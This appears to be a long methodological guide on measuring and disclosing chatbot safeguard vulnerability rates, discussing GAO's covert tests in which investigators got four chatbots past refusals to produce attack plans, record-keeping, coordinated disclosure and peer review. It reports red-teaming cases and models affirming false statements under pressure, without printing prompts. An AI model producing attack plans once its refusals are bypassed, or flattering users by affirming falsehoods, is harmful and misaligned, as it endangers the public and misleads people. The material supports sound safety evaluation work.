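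The tests took place in November and December 2025, so the results were at least two months old when they came out. In that time, ChatGPT and Gemini had acquired new models but kept their names. The companies' replies don't refute the results for the older systems. They are claims about newer systems, which need their own tests. The researchers themselves were unsure how Claude would behave if they tested it again, NDTV reports, because Anthropic had recently dropped a long-standing safety pledge. (GAO also limited its findings to the versions available at the time, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).)

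An evaluator can reduce this problem by repeating part of a test just before publication. For the ten chatbots, running each scenario once more would have taken 180 short conversations. If the companies have already seen the prompts, the evaluator should add some new ones, in case a company has fixed only the examples it saw.

A later report from the same campaign group shows how much test conditions can change a rate. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which slightly misnames the group, reports that 41% of ChatGPT's answers to simulated children were harmful. With "simple bypass techniques", the figure rose to 82%. A headline about ChatGPT could use either percentage. Neither can be compared with the earlier results for violent attacks, because the requests were different and OpenAI had changed the product.

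### What official guidance asks evaluators to keep

CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, its guidance on automated tests of language models, as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes AI 800-2 as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. It covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's advice on statistical models is in a separate publication, AI 800-3. Later in 2026, the Network based its own guide on the January version of AI 800-2, which it still cites as a draft.

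The Network wants evaluators to keep full logs of everything the model received, wrote, and did with its tools. They should also keep the grader's work. An evaluator can then use the logs to regrade old answers with a better grader, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. Another person can use them to check whether the published percentage matches the answers.

Alongside the logs, evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the settings, the wording around each prompt, the scoring rules and the commit hash, which identifies the exact state of the code. If somebody later finds a bug, they can use the hash to identify which results it affected. The Network recommends numbering each version of the test as well, so that readers can tell a corrected typing error from a redesigned test.

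Evaluators should try the test on a few prompts before a full run. This can reveal that the software isn't saving answers, or that the grader is reading the prompt instead of the reply. The Network suggests alternating between small runs and larger ones until everything works, and labelling every log as a debugging, development or final run. The labels stop anyone from mistaking a failed trial for a result, or from choosing the most striking run and calling it final.

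Following the advice to check that early results are "broadly in the expected range" can bias a vulnerability test if evaluators look for bugs only when a rate seems too low. Selective reruns bias results in the same way. It is safer to look for specific faults, such as missing answers, whatever the rate is.

The Network also tells evaluators not to adjust a test using the same items that produce the final result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and the rest for the final test. An evaluator with 100 prompts would then have only 20 to 30 left, too few for a precise vulnerability rate. An evaluator who isn't developing a new attack can usually set aside far fewer prompts for adjustments.

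### Reading the answers

Summary figures can hide simple faults, so the Network advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed or unusual runs. The transcripts may show that a model misunderstood the instructions, used the wrong format or refused subtly. In a large test, keyword searches and AI scanners can help find such cases, but people should check a sample of the AI scanners' results.

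Suppose Model X fails on 30 of 100 prompts and 12 others return an error message, which the evaluator's program counts as refusals. If the server was overloaded, the model answered only 88 prompts and its vulnerability rate is 34%. If a safety filter blocked the 12 requests, they are refusals and 30% is correct. The evaluator can't tell which rate is right without reading the error messages.

A host can also introduce faults by compressing the model too heavily, running it with buggy software, or using the wrong template to separate the user's words from the model's. The Network advises evaluators to run a small test, compare the result with the developer's scores or other published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy.

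To check that a hosted copy matches the developer's model, a short test of ability may work better than published vulnerability rates, which are often hard to compare because evaluators use such different attacks and graders. If the developer reports 82% on a public maths test and the hosted copy scores 60%, the evaluator should find out why before publishing anything about the copy's safeguards. A normal maths score doesn't prove that the safeguards are intact, since compression may affect refusals more than arithmetic.

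### Safeguard tests are out of scope

The guide has a serious limitation for vulnerability rates because the Network excludes safeguard testing from its scope, including automated tests of whether a model refuses. The Network also excludes the interpretation of results, and says future publications may cover the areas it leaves out. NIST's draft concentrates on capabilities too, although NIST notes in the introduction that many of the practices apply to other properties, such as robustness.

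In a capability test, refusals get in the way of finding out what a model can do, and the Network suggests that the evaluator may need to adjust her prompts to reduce them. In a safeguard test, she is measuring refusals, so each adjustment that reduces them is part of an attack. She therefore has to record how many versions of the prompt she tried on each model.

Most of the advice on record-keeping still applies to vulnerability rates. The Network asks capability evaluators to state whether safeguards were on or off, justify the choice, and document the methods and effects of any attempt to get past them. It also asks them to grade every model's answers the same way, even if the prompts differ, which is just as important for a vulnerability rate.

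A standard for safeguard tests would also have to cover the user's stated age, parental settings, warnings or suspensions during the test, answers that disappear, and whether the developer knew which accounts belonged to the testers. It would have to cover storage too, because a full log of successful attacks may contain dangerous instructions. An evaluator can keep the full log but restrict who sees it, and may have to withhold some prompts from the public for the same reason.

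NIST's more recent draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), introduces AI 200-2, a four-stage method for designing assessments of almost any AI system. It could help an organisation plan a safeguard test, but it isn't specific to safeguards, so it doesn't fill the gap. The Network also points to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to be reproducible, with evidence that their results are valid beyond the test. That is a useful goal, but an evaluator still has to decide what to record.

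### A record for one test

The record below is for the test that gave Model X a vulnerability rate of 30%. All values are invented. The last two columns mark which entries a reader needs to repeat the test and which she needs to judge whether the result still applies.

| Item | Entry | Repeat | Still applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Share of 100 fraud requests on which the model failed, with one attempt each | Yes | Yes |
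| Model version | Model X, version dated 3 February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Access route | Programming interface | Yes | Yes |
| Host | The developer | Yes | Yes |
| Compression | Unknown; the developer declined to say | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | None from the evaluator; any added by the developer is unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | Medium (the default) | Yes | Yes |
| Other settings | Temperature 1.0; answers limited to 2,000 tokens | Yes | |
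| Tools | Web search off | Yes | Yes |
| Filters | Standard filters on; four blocked requests counted as refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Account | New business account, adult user, United Kingdom, no warnings | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation | One message, in English, with no saved memory | Yes | Yes |
| Test dates | 9 to 11 March 2026 | | Yes |
| Prompts | Set 1.2.0, available to approved researchers | Yes | |
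| Errors | Three server errors, each sent again once | Yes | |
| Grader | Model G, version dated 12 January 2026, with instructions 2.1 | Yes | |
| Grader's error rates | 95% true positives and 5% false positives, from 200 human labels | Yes | |
| Code | Commit 7f3a91c | Yes | |
| Check for a faulty model | 81% on a public maths test; the developer reports 82% | Yes | |
| Logs | All prompts, answers and verdicts, with restricted access | Yes | |
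| Later changes | A newer version became the default on 20 May 2026 | | Yes |

Suppose a bank reads this record in October 2026. Its staff use Model X on the developer's website, with web search on and the newer version as the default. This system differs from the tested one in version, access route and tools, so the bank should treat the 30% as a reason to ask for a new test rather than as an estimate of its own risk. The figure would be much more relevant if the bank still used the February version through the programming interface with the same settings. Even then, the developer might have changed its filters unannounced, and the bank could resend some of the prompts to check.

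A researcher who wants to check the original 30% also needs the prompts, code and grader, and has to rerun the test before the developer withdraws the February version. After that, she can still regrade the saved answers, but she can't collect new ones from the same system.

The evaluator should write "unknown" where a company won't answer a question, because readers may take a blank to mean that the item didn't matter. She should also record each model's settings separately. If Model X had web search and Model Y didn't, a single entry of "default settings" for both would hide a difference that could explain the gap between their rates.

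A newsroom or small charity may not have time for all of this, and the Network has not settled which practices evaluators with little money should put first. The most urgent things to record are the version, access route, account details, date and full answers, because they may be impossible to recover later. If the chatbot's website doesn't display a version, the evaluator can ask the company which one it was serving that day. A dated screen recording will capture much of the rest, including any answer the chatbot shows and then deletes.

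## What should developers and the public be told, and when?

A full log of a safeguard test may contain working instructions for a crime. The evaluator has to decide how much to show the developer, how much to publish, and which to do first. GAO faced these decisions in 2026, after secretly testing four chatbots.

### Four covert tests

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI products to threaten national security and the economy. MeriTalk reports that GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose four American products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Investigators posing as ordinary users tested each product once in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans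 in test* (2026) reports that the developers didn't know about the tests.

GAO reports that all four products had safeguards that hindered its investigators at first, such as refusals, removed information and suspended accounts. The investigators bypassed these safeguards with common techniques and obtained a plan from each product in under 12 hours. GAO's results table labels the products Platforms A to D. A and B suggested vehicle bombs, C suggested attacking the grid with a drone, and D suggested attacking it with firearms. GAO didn't publish which product was which, or the prompts and methods its investigators used. According to IBTimes UK, GAO feared these details could help others reproduce the experiments.

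GAO investigators did research, visited sites and consulted experts to find out whether the plans would work. A bomb squad commander read the instructions for a bomb and confirmed that it would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). For safety, GAO modified some checks and left some instructions untested. It judged the plans "largely viable" but found a proposed date that didn't match a scheduled event, inaccurate maps, and physical barriers that a chatbot had overlooked.

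Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told Cybernews that the two products that produced bombing plans were "free of hallucinations" (invented facts). The wrong date makes that doubtful, because FedScoop reports that only two of the four plans gave an exact date, and Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies those two as the bomb plans.

GAO's tests show that the products can fail, and the expert checks make that evidence strong. But with one success in one trial, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 2.5% to 100%. Even if all four tests counted as trials of the same thing, the interval would run from about 40% to 100%. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons. The scenarios also differed, so a product that helped plan a bombing may be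 no more vulnerable than one that helped plan an attack on the grid.

### What the companies replied

GAO dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18, with written responses from all four companies. Each said its products had improved since the spring. Google pointed to its rules against dangerous uses, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had improved "every layer" of its technology. These claims may be true, but they are about systems that GAO didn't test.

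OpenAI gave the most detailed reply. It reviewed 325 responses and sent the original requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that OpenAI judged three of the original responses to fall short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. GAO's report contains no independent check of this retest.

Three bad responses in 325 would be a vulnerability rate of 0.9%. GAO ran one test on ChatGPT and it succeeded, a rate of 100%. The same conversations can produce both figures, because the first counts individual responses and the second counts whole attempts to obtain a plan. An attacker can ignore the refusals and use the other responses, and may also be able to combine several answers that OpenAI would consider harmless on their own.

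The replay doesn't show that an attacker would fail against Astra. GAO's investigators wrote their later requests after seeing how ChatGPT had answered the earlier ones. If Astra refuses the third request in a series, a real attacker will rephrase it or try something else, whereas a replay sends the fourth request as originally written. OpenAI has evidence that the old requests work less well on the new model, but someone would have to attack that model from the beginning to find out whether new requests would work.

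Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline, such as people planning the same attacks with an ordinary search engine. GAO accepted that many of the details were already available online. It said that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation. Yet GAO says in its public summary that the chatbots produced viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". That may well be right, but without the comparison it is only an estimate.

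OpenAI also asked which parts of the plans came from ChatGPT, a reasonable question because investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

### What the headlines added

GAO's fairly careful title describes covert testing that "used common platforms to create viable attack plans", which presents the investigators as creating the plans and the chatbots as their tools. The headline of CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) attributes the planning to the platforms, "when asked to". That phrase leaves out the refusals and the work of getting past them, although the article describes both.

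GAO set no pass mark when it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and it gave two of the products a different task from the other two. Its tests can't establish that the four are equally unsafe, nor can they rank them. Yet the Hindustan Times headline *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok fail US safety tests* (2026) suggests that all four took the same standard test, and a reader could conclude that they are equally unsafe.

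Senator Hassan said that a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". The investigators who took less than 12 hours already knew how to bypass safeguards and filled in the plans from their own experience. GAO warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Hassan will soon chair the Senate's homeland security committee and wants new laws, so any difference between GAO's findings and how people repeat them could affect legislation.

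None of these headlines ranks the four companies. Journalists couldn't have written such a ranking, because GAO had withheld the names behind the letters.

GAO's approach combined several decisions that an evaluator should make separately: whether to warn the developer, whether to give it the data it needs to reproduce the failure, whether to print its reply, and whether to name it.

### Whether to warn the developer

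A developer warned before the test could watch the accounts or tighten its filters for a few weeks, so the evaluator would usually learn little about how the developer treats an unknown customer. GAO tested in secret, so it could observe that one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of chat histories, though auditors couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

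GAO has long warned the organisations it tests undercover once the test is over. *Investigative Operations*, its 2007 testimony to Congress, describes a "corrective action briefing" after each covert operation. Investigators tell officials that they have been tested, share the results and, if necessary, suggest remedies.

The main reason to warn the developer first is to let it protect people before anyone else learns of the weakness. The developer may also spot a mistake, such as testing an old version through an unofficial website. But it can also quietly block the evaluator's examples and then tell journalists that the failures no longer occur. A warning also gives it time to prepare a publicity campaign or a legal threat.

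The evaluator can remove most of this risk by finishing her tests and saving her logs before she contacts the developer, because a later repair can't change the logs. If the developer then blocks her examples, some users may be safer, and she can publish both the original result and the date of the repair.

A serious danger justifies an earlier warning. If Model X gives usable instructions for a bomb on the second day of a six-week study, the evaluator should report it at once, even if the developer then changes the model and spoils the remaining tests. She can record the change and treat the results before and after it as belonging to different systems. GAO tested in spring and the companies' letters date from the autumn, and a gap of months would be far too long before a first warning about usable bomb instructions.

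### Whether to give it the data

A developer told only that its model "helped plan an attack" can't do much about it. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic's head of federal affairs thanked GAO for its care with sensitive material and asked for any further detail it could share "so that we can reproduce the results". Anthropic said it might use the details to strengthen its safeguards. The same details would let a company contest a finding, since it can't point out that the grader misread an answer without seeing that answer.

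If a product runs on the developer's own servers, the evaluator may not have to send much. The developer may already have the conversations, and she can tell it which account and dates to check. OpenAI evidently had GAO's requests, either from GAO or from its own records, because it replayed them. If the evaluator ran an open model on her own computer, the developer has no records and depends entirely on what she sends.

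The best reason to hold back some prompts is that companies may train their models on the ones they receive. A model trained on those prompts would do well on them without necessarily becoming safer, and nobody could use them in a fair test again.

The evaluator can avoid this by disclosing only part of the test. Suppose she divides 100 prompts at random into two sets of 50, and Model X fails on 15 in each. She gives the developer one set. When the developer announces a repair, she runs both sets again, and the model fails on 1 of the disclosed prompts and 12 of the others. The developer has mostly fixed the prompts it was shown. If the model had failed on only 1 in each set, the repair would have been general. The split must be random, because otherwise the model could do better on the disclosed prompts just because they were easier. If the prompts have already passed through the developer's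 service, the developer could find the hidden set in its records, so the evaluator should write new prompts for the later comparison.

The evaluator should offer every developer the same kind of data about its own model. If one developer has all its transcripts and another has only a one-page summary, the first can challenge far more of the grader's verdicts, and its rate will probably fall further.

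### Whether to print the reply

Company replies take up space and are often dull, and many consist of assurances that the company takes safety seriously. A reader may also think that a confident denial cancels out a careful measurement.

A company's reply can contain facts that no outsider could have discovered. SpaceXAI told GAO that it moderates accounts according to risk, and that the paid American accounts used in GAO's tests pose less risk than free or foreign ones. If that is right, GAO's result for Grok may not apply to someone with a free account. Anthropic's letter led GAO to state plainly that its tests couldn't support comparisons. Both replies helped readers, even though each company had an interest in making the findings look less damaging.

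The evaluator should invite the developer to reply, publish the reply in full with her answer beside it, and mark which of its claims she has checked. For example, she could write, "OpenAI says a newer model refuses these requests; we haven't tested it." Such a note is especially useful when a study takes a long time to appear, because readers need to know if the developer says the results are for an older version. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the tests took place "months ago on an older version of ChatGPT".

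If the company doesn't reply by the deadline, the evaluator should say so and publish. She shouldn't interpret the silence as agreement.

### Whether to name the model

GMA News' *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reported on tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which chatbots helped imaginary attackers. Parents who read it could act on the results only if they knew which chatbots had helped. Naming a product also lets other evaluators test it and gives its developer a commercial reason to fix the problem.

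GAO had two good reasons not to connect names with results. A would-be bomber might have gone straight to the product that wrote a bomb plan, and readers would have compared results that weren't comparable. The first reason is weaker, because common techniques worked on all four products and an attacker could have started with any of them. But if GAO had reported that one company's chatbot planned a bombing and another's planned a power cut, many people would have decided that the first chatbot was worse, regardless of any caveats in the methodology.

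As a compromise, GAO named the four products but concealed which result belonged to which. This was fair because all four had failed. If only three had failed, readers would not have known which one passed, and its developer would have shared the blame for the other three. An evaluator with mixed results should either identify each product's result or not name the products at all.

Anonymity is also hard to keep. Walsh said that one company, which he didn't name, had discussed more than 300 prompts with GAO and had sorted the outcomes into harmless answers, refusals and redirections. OpenAI's reply mentions 325 responses, so anyone who reads both accounts can guess which company he meant. That doesn't reveal which letter stands for OpenAI in the table, but a few more such details might.

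A good rule is to name a model when the evidence supports the claim being made about it. One confirmed failure is enough to support "In one test, Model X gave our investigators usable instructions", but "Model X is less safe than Model Y" requires comparable tests with enough prompts. An evaluator who has evidence only for the first claim can publish it and decline to produce a table comparing models. If naming the model would help attackers, she can withhold the name for a fixed period and release it afterwards, for example once the developer has withdrawn the tested version.

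### How software researchers disclose flaws

Computer-security researchers have faced similar questions for decades, and their usual answer is coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the program's maker. The company confirms the flaw and sends users a fix. The researcher then publishes the details so that others can check the fix and learn from the mistake.

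Researchers set deadlines because some companies would otherwise put off fixes indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports to the companies affected, normally allows 45 days. After the deadline, they can publish the flaw even if the company hasn't fixed it.

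A typical software flaw occurs every time someone sends the same input to the same version, but AI models are less predictable. Suppose an attack on Model X works on 10% of attempts. A developer who tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing ten refusals, and may honestly reply that it can't reproduce the problem. The evaluator should therefore report the prompt, the number of attempts, and how many succeeded.

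A developer needs many tests to show that a repair worked. After ten refusals in a row, the attack's true success rate could still be over 25%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 refusals in a row, and it has to be sure that its grader isn't missing successful attacks.

Attacks also carry over from one company's model to another's. GAO's investigators got past all four companies' safeguards with common techniques. An evaluator who warns only the developer of Model X leaves users of Model Y exposed, and publication may show attackers how to reach them. But warning ten developers makes a leak more likely. Software has a similar problem because many products share code, and coordinators such as the CERT center exist partly to contact everyone affected. An AI evaluator can do the same on a small scale by trying the attack on several models, then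 warning every company whose model failed and giving them all the same deadline.

The biggest difference from software bugs is that a model may have no definite fault to repair. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code. A developer that wants a model to stop writing fraud scripts can retrain it, change its instructions or add a filter, but each of these may block some wordings of the request and miss others. A strict filter may also refuse a bank employee writing a training course on fraud. An evaluator who promises to wait until the problem is fixed may therefore never publish.

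The case for a long wait before publication is weaker for AI models than for ordinary software. Software companies need time partly because millions of users have to install the fix. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change a filter for all its users at once. Nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so secrecy protects their users only until attackers find the same weakness.

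An evaluator should set separate timetables for publishing the vulnerability rate and the attack prompts. A statement that Model X failed on 30% of fraud requests gives an attacker very little help, and it doesn't identify a specific flaw for the developer to fix. Ten working days before publication would usually be enough for the developer to check the facts and write a reply. The working attack prompts can stay private for much longer, or permanently if they are dangerous enough.

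An evaluator should also read the terms of any official reporting channel before using it. Some companies run bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, and some of these require participants to keep their findings confidential. An evaluator who accepts such terms may give up the right to tell anyone else about the failure. An ordinary letter to the company doesn't carry that obligation.

### When review becomes a veto

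A developer that comments on a draft can gradually gain control of it by asking for another two weeks, then for more transcripts, then for a meeting with its engineers. Each request may be reasonable, but together they delay publication until the company can say that the tested model is out of date. The pressure to agree is greatest on evaluators who need the company's permission for their next study. GAO was in a better position because it tested products that anybody could use and didn't need the developers' cooperation.

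Even honest comments from a developer can bias a rate. Suppose the grader flags 30 of Model X's 100 answers. Five of those are harmless, but the grader has also missed five real failures, so the true rate is still 30%. The developer reports the five harmless answers and has no reason to mention the five missed failures. If the evaluator corrects only the errors she hears about, she will publish 25%. A company with a large staff will also find more of the errors that count against it than a small one will, which distorts the comparison between them.

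She can still use the comments. If a complaint reveals a type of grading error, she should search every model's answers for that error and its opposite. If it concerns a single answer, she should have someone reread that answer along with a sample of unflagged ones.

Before sending out the draft, the evaluator should give every company the same deadline for comments and the same publication date. She should extend these dates only for a reason she is willing to publish, such as a serious danger that the developer is about to remove. She should also tell the companies that she will publish their comments, because a company is less likely to make a weak or threatening argument if the public will read it. The published report should list any changes she made in response to the comments.

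The developer shouldn't have a right of approval. If the evaluator needs special access, she should get a written agreement that she can publish before testing begins, when neither side knows the result. The agreement can let the developer point out factual errors, trade secrets and dangerous details. It should also name someone independent to settle disputes about what is dangerous, or the developer could get embarrassing findings removed by calling them dangerous.

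Some developers will refuse access to an evaluator who insists on these protections, who will then have to test the public version, perhaps without knowing exactly what it is. For a published comparison of named products, this shallower test is usually more useful than a deeper one that developers allow to be published only when the results are favorable.

### Checking a result without the prompts

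Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" at GAO about whether to publish its findings, but that staying quiet would have been like "putting your head in the sand". GAO published the findings but withheld the prompts, which makes its results hard to check. Outsiders have to trust its account of what the chatbots wrote and what the investigators added.

Science normally depends on other people being able to repeat an experiment, but repeating one of these tests could produce another bomb plan. This conflict affects less of the material than evaluators sometimes assume. A test prompt may contain a harmful request, a technique for getting past the safeguards, and details that the tester supplied. An evaluator can usually publish a plain request for a fake invoice because it teaches a criminal nothing. The technique may be more dangerous to publish, and the model's answer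 may be the most dangerous.

She can also publish every verdict without publishing every prompt. Each row of the file would give a number in place of the prompt, along with the type of request, the model, the attempt and the grader's decision. Readers could then recalculate the rate and its interval, compare two models prompt by prompt, and see whether a few prompts produced most of the failures. They couldn't tell whether the prompts asked for something forbidden or whether the grader was right. Checking that requires someone, though not every reader, to read the originals.

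This division of access would suit the invented test of Model X:

| Material | Public | Approved researchers | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, grading rules and test conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numbered verdicts for every attempt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain requests with no dangerous detail | A sample | Yes | The disclosed set |
| Working attack prompts | No | If they need them for a stated check | Those that worked on its model |
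| Harmful answers | No | On a secure computer | Its own model's |
| New prompts for later tests | No | The second evaluator only | No |

The evaluator should use published criteria, such as relevant experience and secure storage, to decide which researchers to approve. It is better if a university or another institution handles the applications, so that she can't reject people for criticising her work.

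An evaluator who withholds her prompts can show that she hasn't altered them by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file on the day she finishes testing. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a different string. An approved researcher who later receives the prompts can repeat the calculation. If the two strings match, he has the same file that existed on the day the hash was published.

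Small groups that cannot run an access scheme can ask one trusted second evaluator to check the work and publish a short statement. The second evaluator should choose her own random sample of prompts, regrade the saved answers without seeing the first grader's verdicts, and rerun some prompts if the tested version is still available. A small rerun will catch only large errors. If Model X fails on 9 of 30 prompts, the 95% interval is about 17% to 48%, so the rerun could show that a 30% rate is plausible but not that it is exact.

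Before the check, the two evaluators should agree that the second will publish the result whatever it is. The second evaluator also needs to be independent of both the first and the developers, which is hard to arrange. CAISI has the expertise to check GAO's tests, but both belong to the US government. Britain's AISI is outside that government, but it works with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, under voluntary agreements. A check by either would be much better than none, provided the statement disclosed these connections.

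GAO could also publish more details of its test without releasing any prompts. It could say how many requests its investigators sent to each platform, how many the platform refused, and how many hours the test took. It could list the main elements of each plan in general terms, such as target, timing, materials and method, and mark whether the chatbot, an outside source or an investigator supplied each one. That would help answer OpenAI's question about who contributed what, without telling an attacker how to obtain any of those elements.

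## What does peer review catch, and what does it miss?

A second evaluator who regrades saved answers and reruns some of the prompts checks more than most peer reviewers do. Peer reviewers are specialists who advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a study, usually after reading only the written paper. They can notice that an evaluator gave one model ten attempts per prompt and another only one. But they can't tell that the grader mistook refusals for compliance unless they see the answers, or that the evaluator tested last year's model unless the paper records the version.

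### How a rate reaches the public

A preprint is a paper posted online before peer review. Preprint sites screen out obvious nonsense but don't check results. According to *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), a proposal for making published experiments easier to check, the main site for AI research now requires first-time authors to find an endorser. The endorser vouches for the author but not for the paper's results.

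Machine-learning researchers mostly prefer conferences to journals. At NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, each paper gets four or five unpaid reviewers, who each have only a few weeks to read four to six papers. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that conferences should publish refutations, reports that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade. The number of qualified reviewers has grown much more slowly.

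Journals allow more time and can correct or retract an article later. But López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, note that journal reviewers often lack the time or computing power to repeat an experiment. Some readers may also have seen only a version that circulated before review. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026), for example, was available as a preprint before it appeared in a journal.

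Government institutes usually ask colleagues to review a draft, and GAO also invited the companies it had tested to comment. A company or campaign group can publish on its own website without outside approval of the figures. For NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, Lin and Blachez (2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which counts as a failure in this test but as a success in a safeguard test. A reviewer could see from the text alone that readers need separate rates for false answers and non-answers.

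Press releases probably reach the most readers, but peer reviewers don't normally see them.

### How often does anyone look at the code?

Conference reviewers seldom rerun experiments. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that NeurIPS and three other large conferences tell reviewers they are "welcome" to read submitted code but "not required" to.

The three researchers also examined the 74 submissions whose reviews they had overseen for recent computer-vision conferences. Only 16 included any code. Those 16 received 48 reviews, and just two mentioned the code, in both cases to thank the authors for the effort. There is no sign in the reviews that anyone ran the code, though the sample is small and from one field, and some reviewers may have read the code without saying so.

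More authors release code after acceptance. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that about 47% of 2025 papers at five large conferences had working links to at least some code, which leaves outsiders nothing to run for the rest. They describe a marked decline in 2025, but in their tables the share barely changed at the four conferences held in both years, from 49% to 48%.

Reviewers also miss errors that can be found without code. ICML, another large conference, gave a 2022 award to a paper that claimed a new way to protect privacy. Schaeffer and colleagues report that other researchers later showed it protected privacy no better than a naive method. Reviewers make the same mistake if they accept a new attack on a chatbot without asking whether it beats plain repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their examples to support an argument, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

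*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes task validity from outcome validity, which helps explain which errors reviewers find. A test has task validity if succeeding at it requires the ability being measured, and outcome validity if the grader's verdict matches what happened. For a vulnerability rate, task validity depends largely on whether the prompts are requests for forbidden things, which a reviewer can judge by reading them. Outcome validity depends on the grader, and a reviewer needs the model's answers to judge it.

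### Seven chatbots, one of them sarcastic

In 2026, the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* published a comparison of seven named models by University of Arizona researchers. They tested whether the models stuck to the facts in long conversations, so their results aren't vulnerability rates for safeguards. But the study shows what can happen when a ranking of named products goes through peer review.

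The University of Arizona's news release, *Study*, describes three measurements. The researchers repeated false statements during a conversation to see whether the model would affirm them. They used increasingly argumentative prompts to see whether it would give way. They also gave models a second chance to correct their errors.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm false statements, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. DeepSeek-R1 was the most persuadable. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected their errors 100% of the time, which is the only rate in the release. The other results are ranks, and the release includes no individual result for the seventh model, Meta's Llama-3-70B.

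A correction rate of 100% is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors each model made. A model that makes 50 errors and corrects them all scores 100%, while one that makes five and corrects four scores 80%. This may be why Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hardest model to mislead with repeated falsehoods, isn't among the four.

DeepSeek's rank is even harder to interpret. The University of Arizona attributes it mostly to the model's tendency to give sarcastic answers, "which could not be reliably interpreted". Suppose a user insists for the fifth time that the Moon is made of cheese, and the model replies, "Of course, and NASA is hiding the crackers." Taken literally, the model has given way, but most people would say it hasn't. If the researchers couldn't tell, the rank depends on how they counted such answers, and DeepSeek may have been less persuadable than its rank suggests. As with other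 disputed answers, it would be fairer to give two rates, one that counts these answers as giving way and one that doesn't.

The researchers disclosed the problem, and Infobae, an Argentine news site, repeated the caveat along with the rank. But the release opens with the question of which model is the most fallible, persuadable and correctible, which encourages readers to treat the results as a ranking. It also expands LLM as "language learning model" instead of "large language model", a mistake that a specialist would probably have caught.

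All seven models were out of date by the time the study appeared. The newest, DeepSeek R1, was released in January 2025. Anyone choosing a chatbot in September 2026 would have been comparing products such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, which the ranking does not include. The release also leaves some doubt about which models were tested, because Anthropic gave two successive models the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

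Marvin Slepian, a cardiologist and the study's senior author, said in the release that the study had "spanned three years, and there's still the same unfixed characteristics". Tests of these seven models can show that the problems persisted into early 2025, but showing that developers still hadn't fixed them in 2026 would have required testing newer models.

The general findings may outlast the ranking of the models, because a weakness shared by five companies' models is more likely to reappear in their successors than the same ranking is. All seven models were easier to mislead on obscure topics. Some also wavered during a conversation, accepting a false statement, rejecting it and then accepting it again.

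### What other checks can find

The table gives rough expectations, based on what each kind of checker normally gets to see.

| Check | Wrong comparison | Grader fault | Wrong model version | Coding bug | Time | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Often | Rarely | If the paper gives the version | Rarely | Weeks or months | Unpaid reviewers |
| Colleague outside the project | Often | If he reads the answers | If he reads the logs | Sometimes | Days | The evaluator's employer |
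| Review of code and logs | Sometimes | If it includes the answers | Usually | Often | Hours or days | The evaluator or unpaid reviewers |
| Independent rerun of a sample | If the team also reads the draft | If people regrade the answers | Often | Often | Days or weeks | The evaluator or a funder |
| Comments on a preprint | Often | If the answers are public | If the logs are public | If the code is public | Unpredictable | The commenters |
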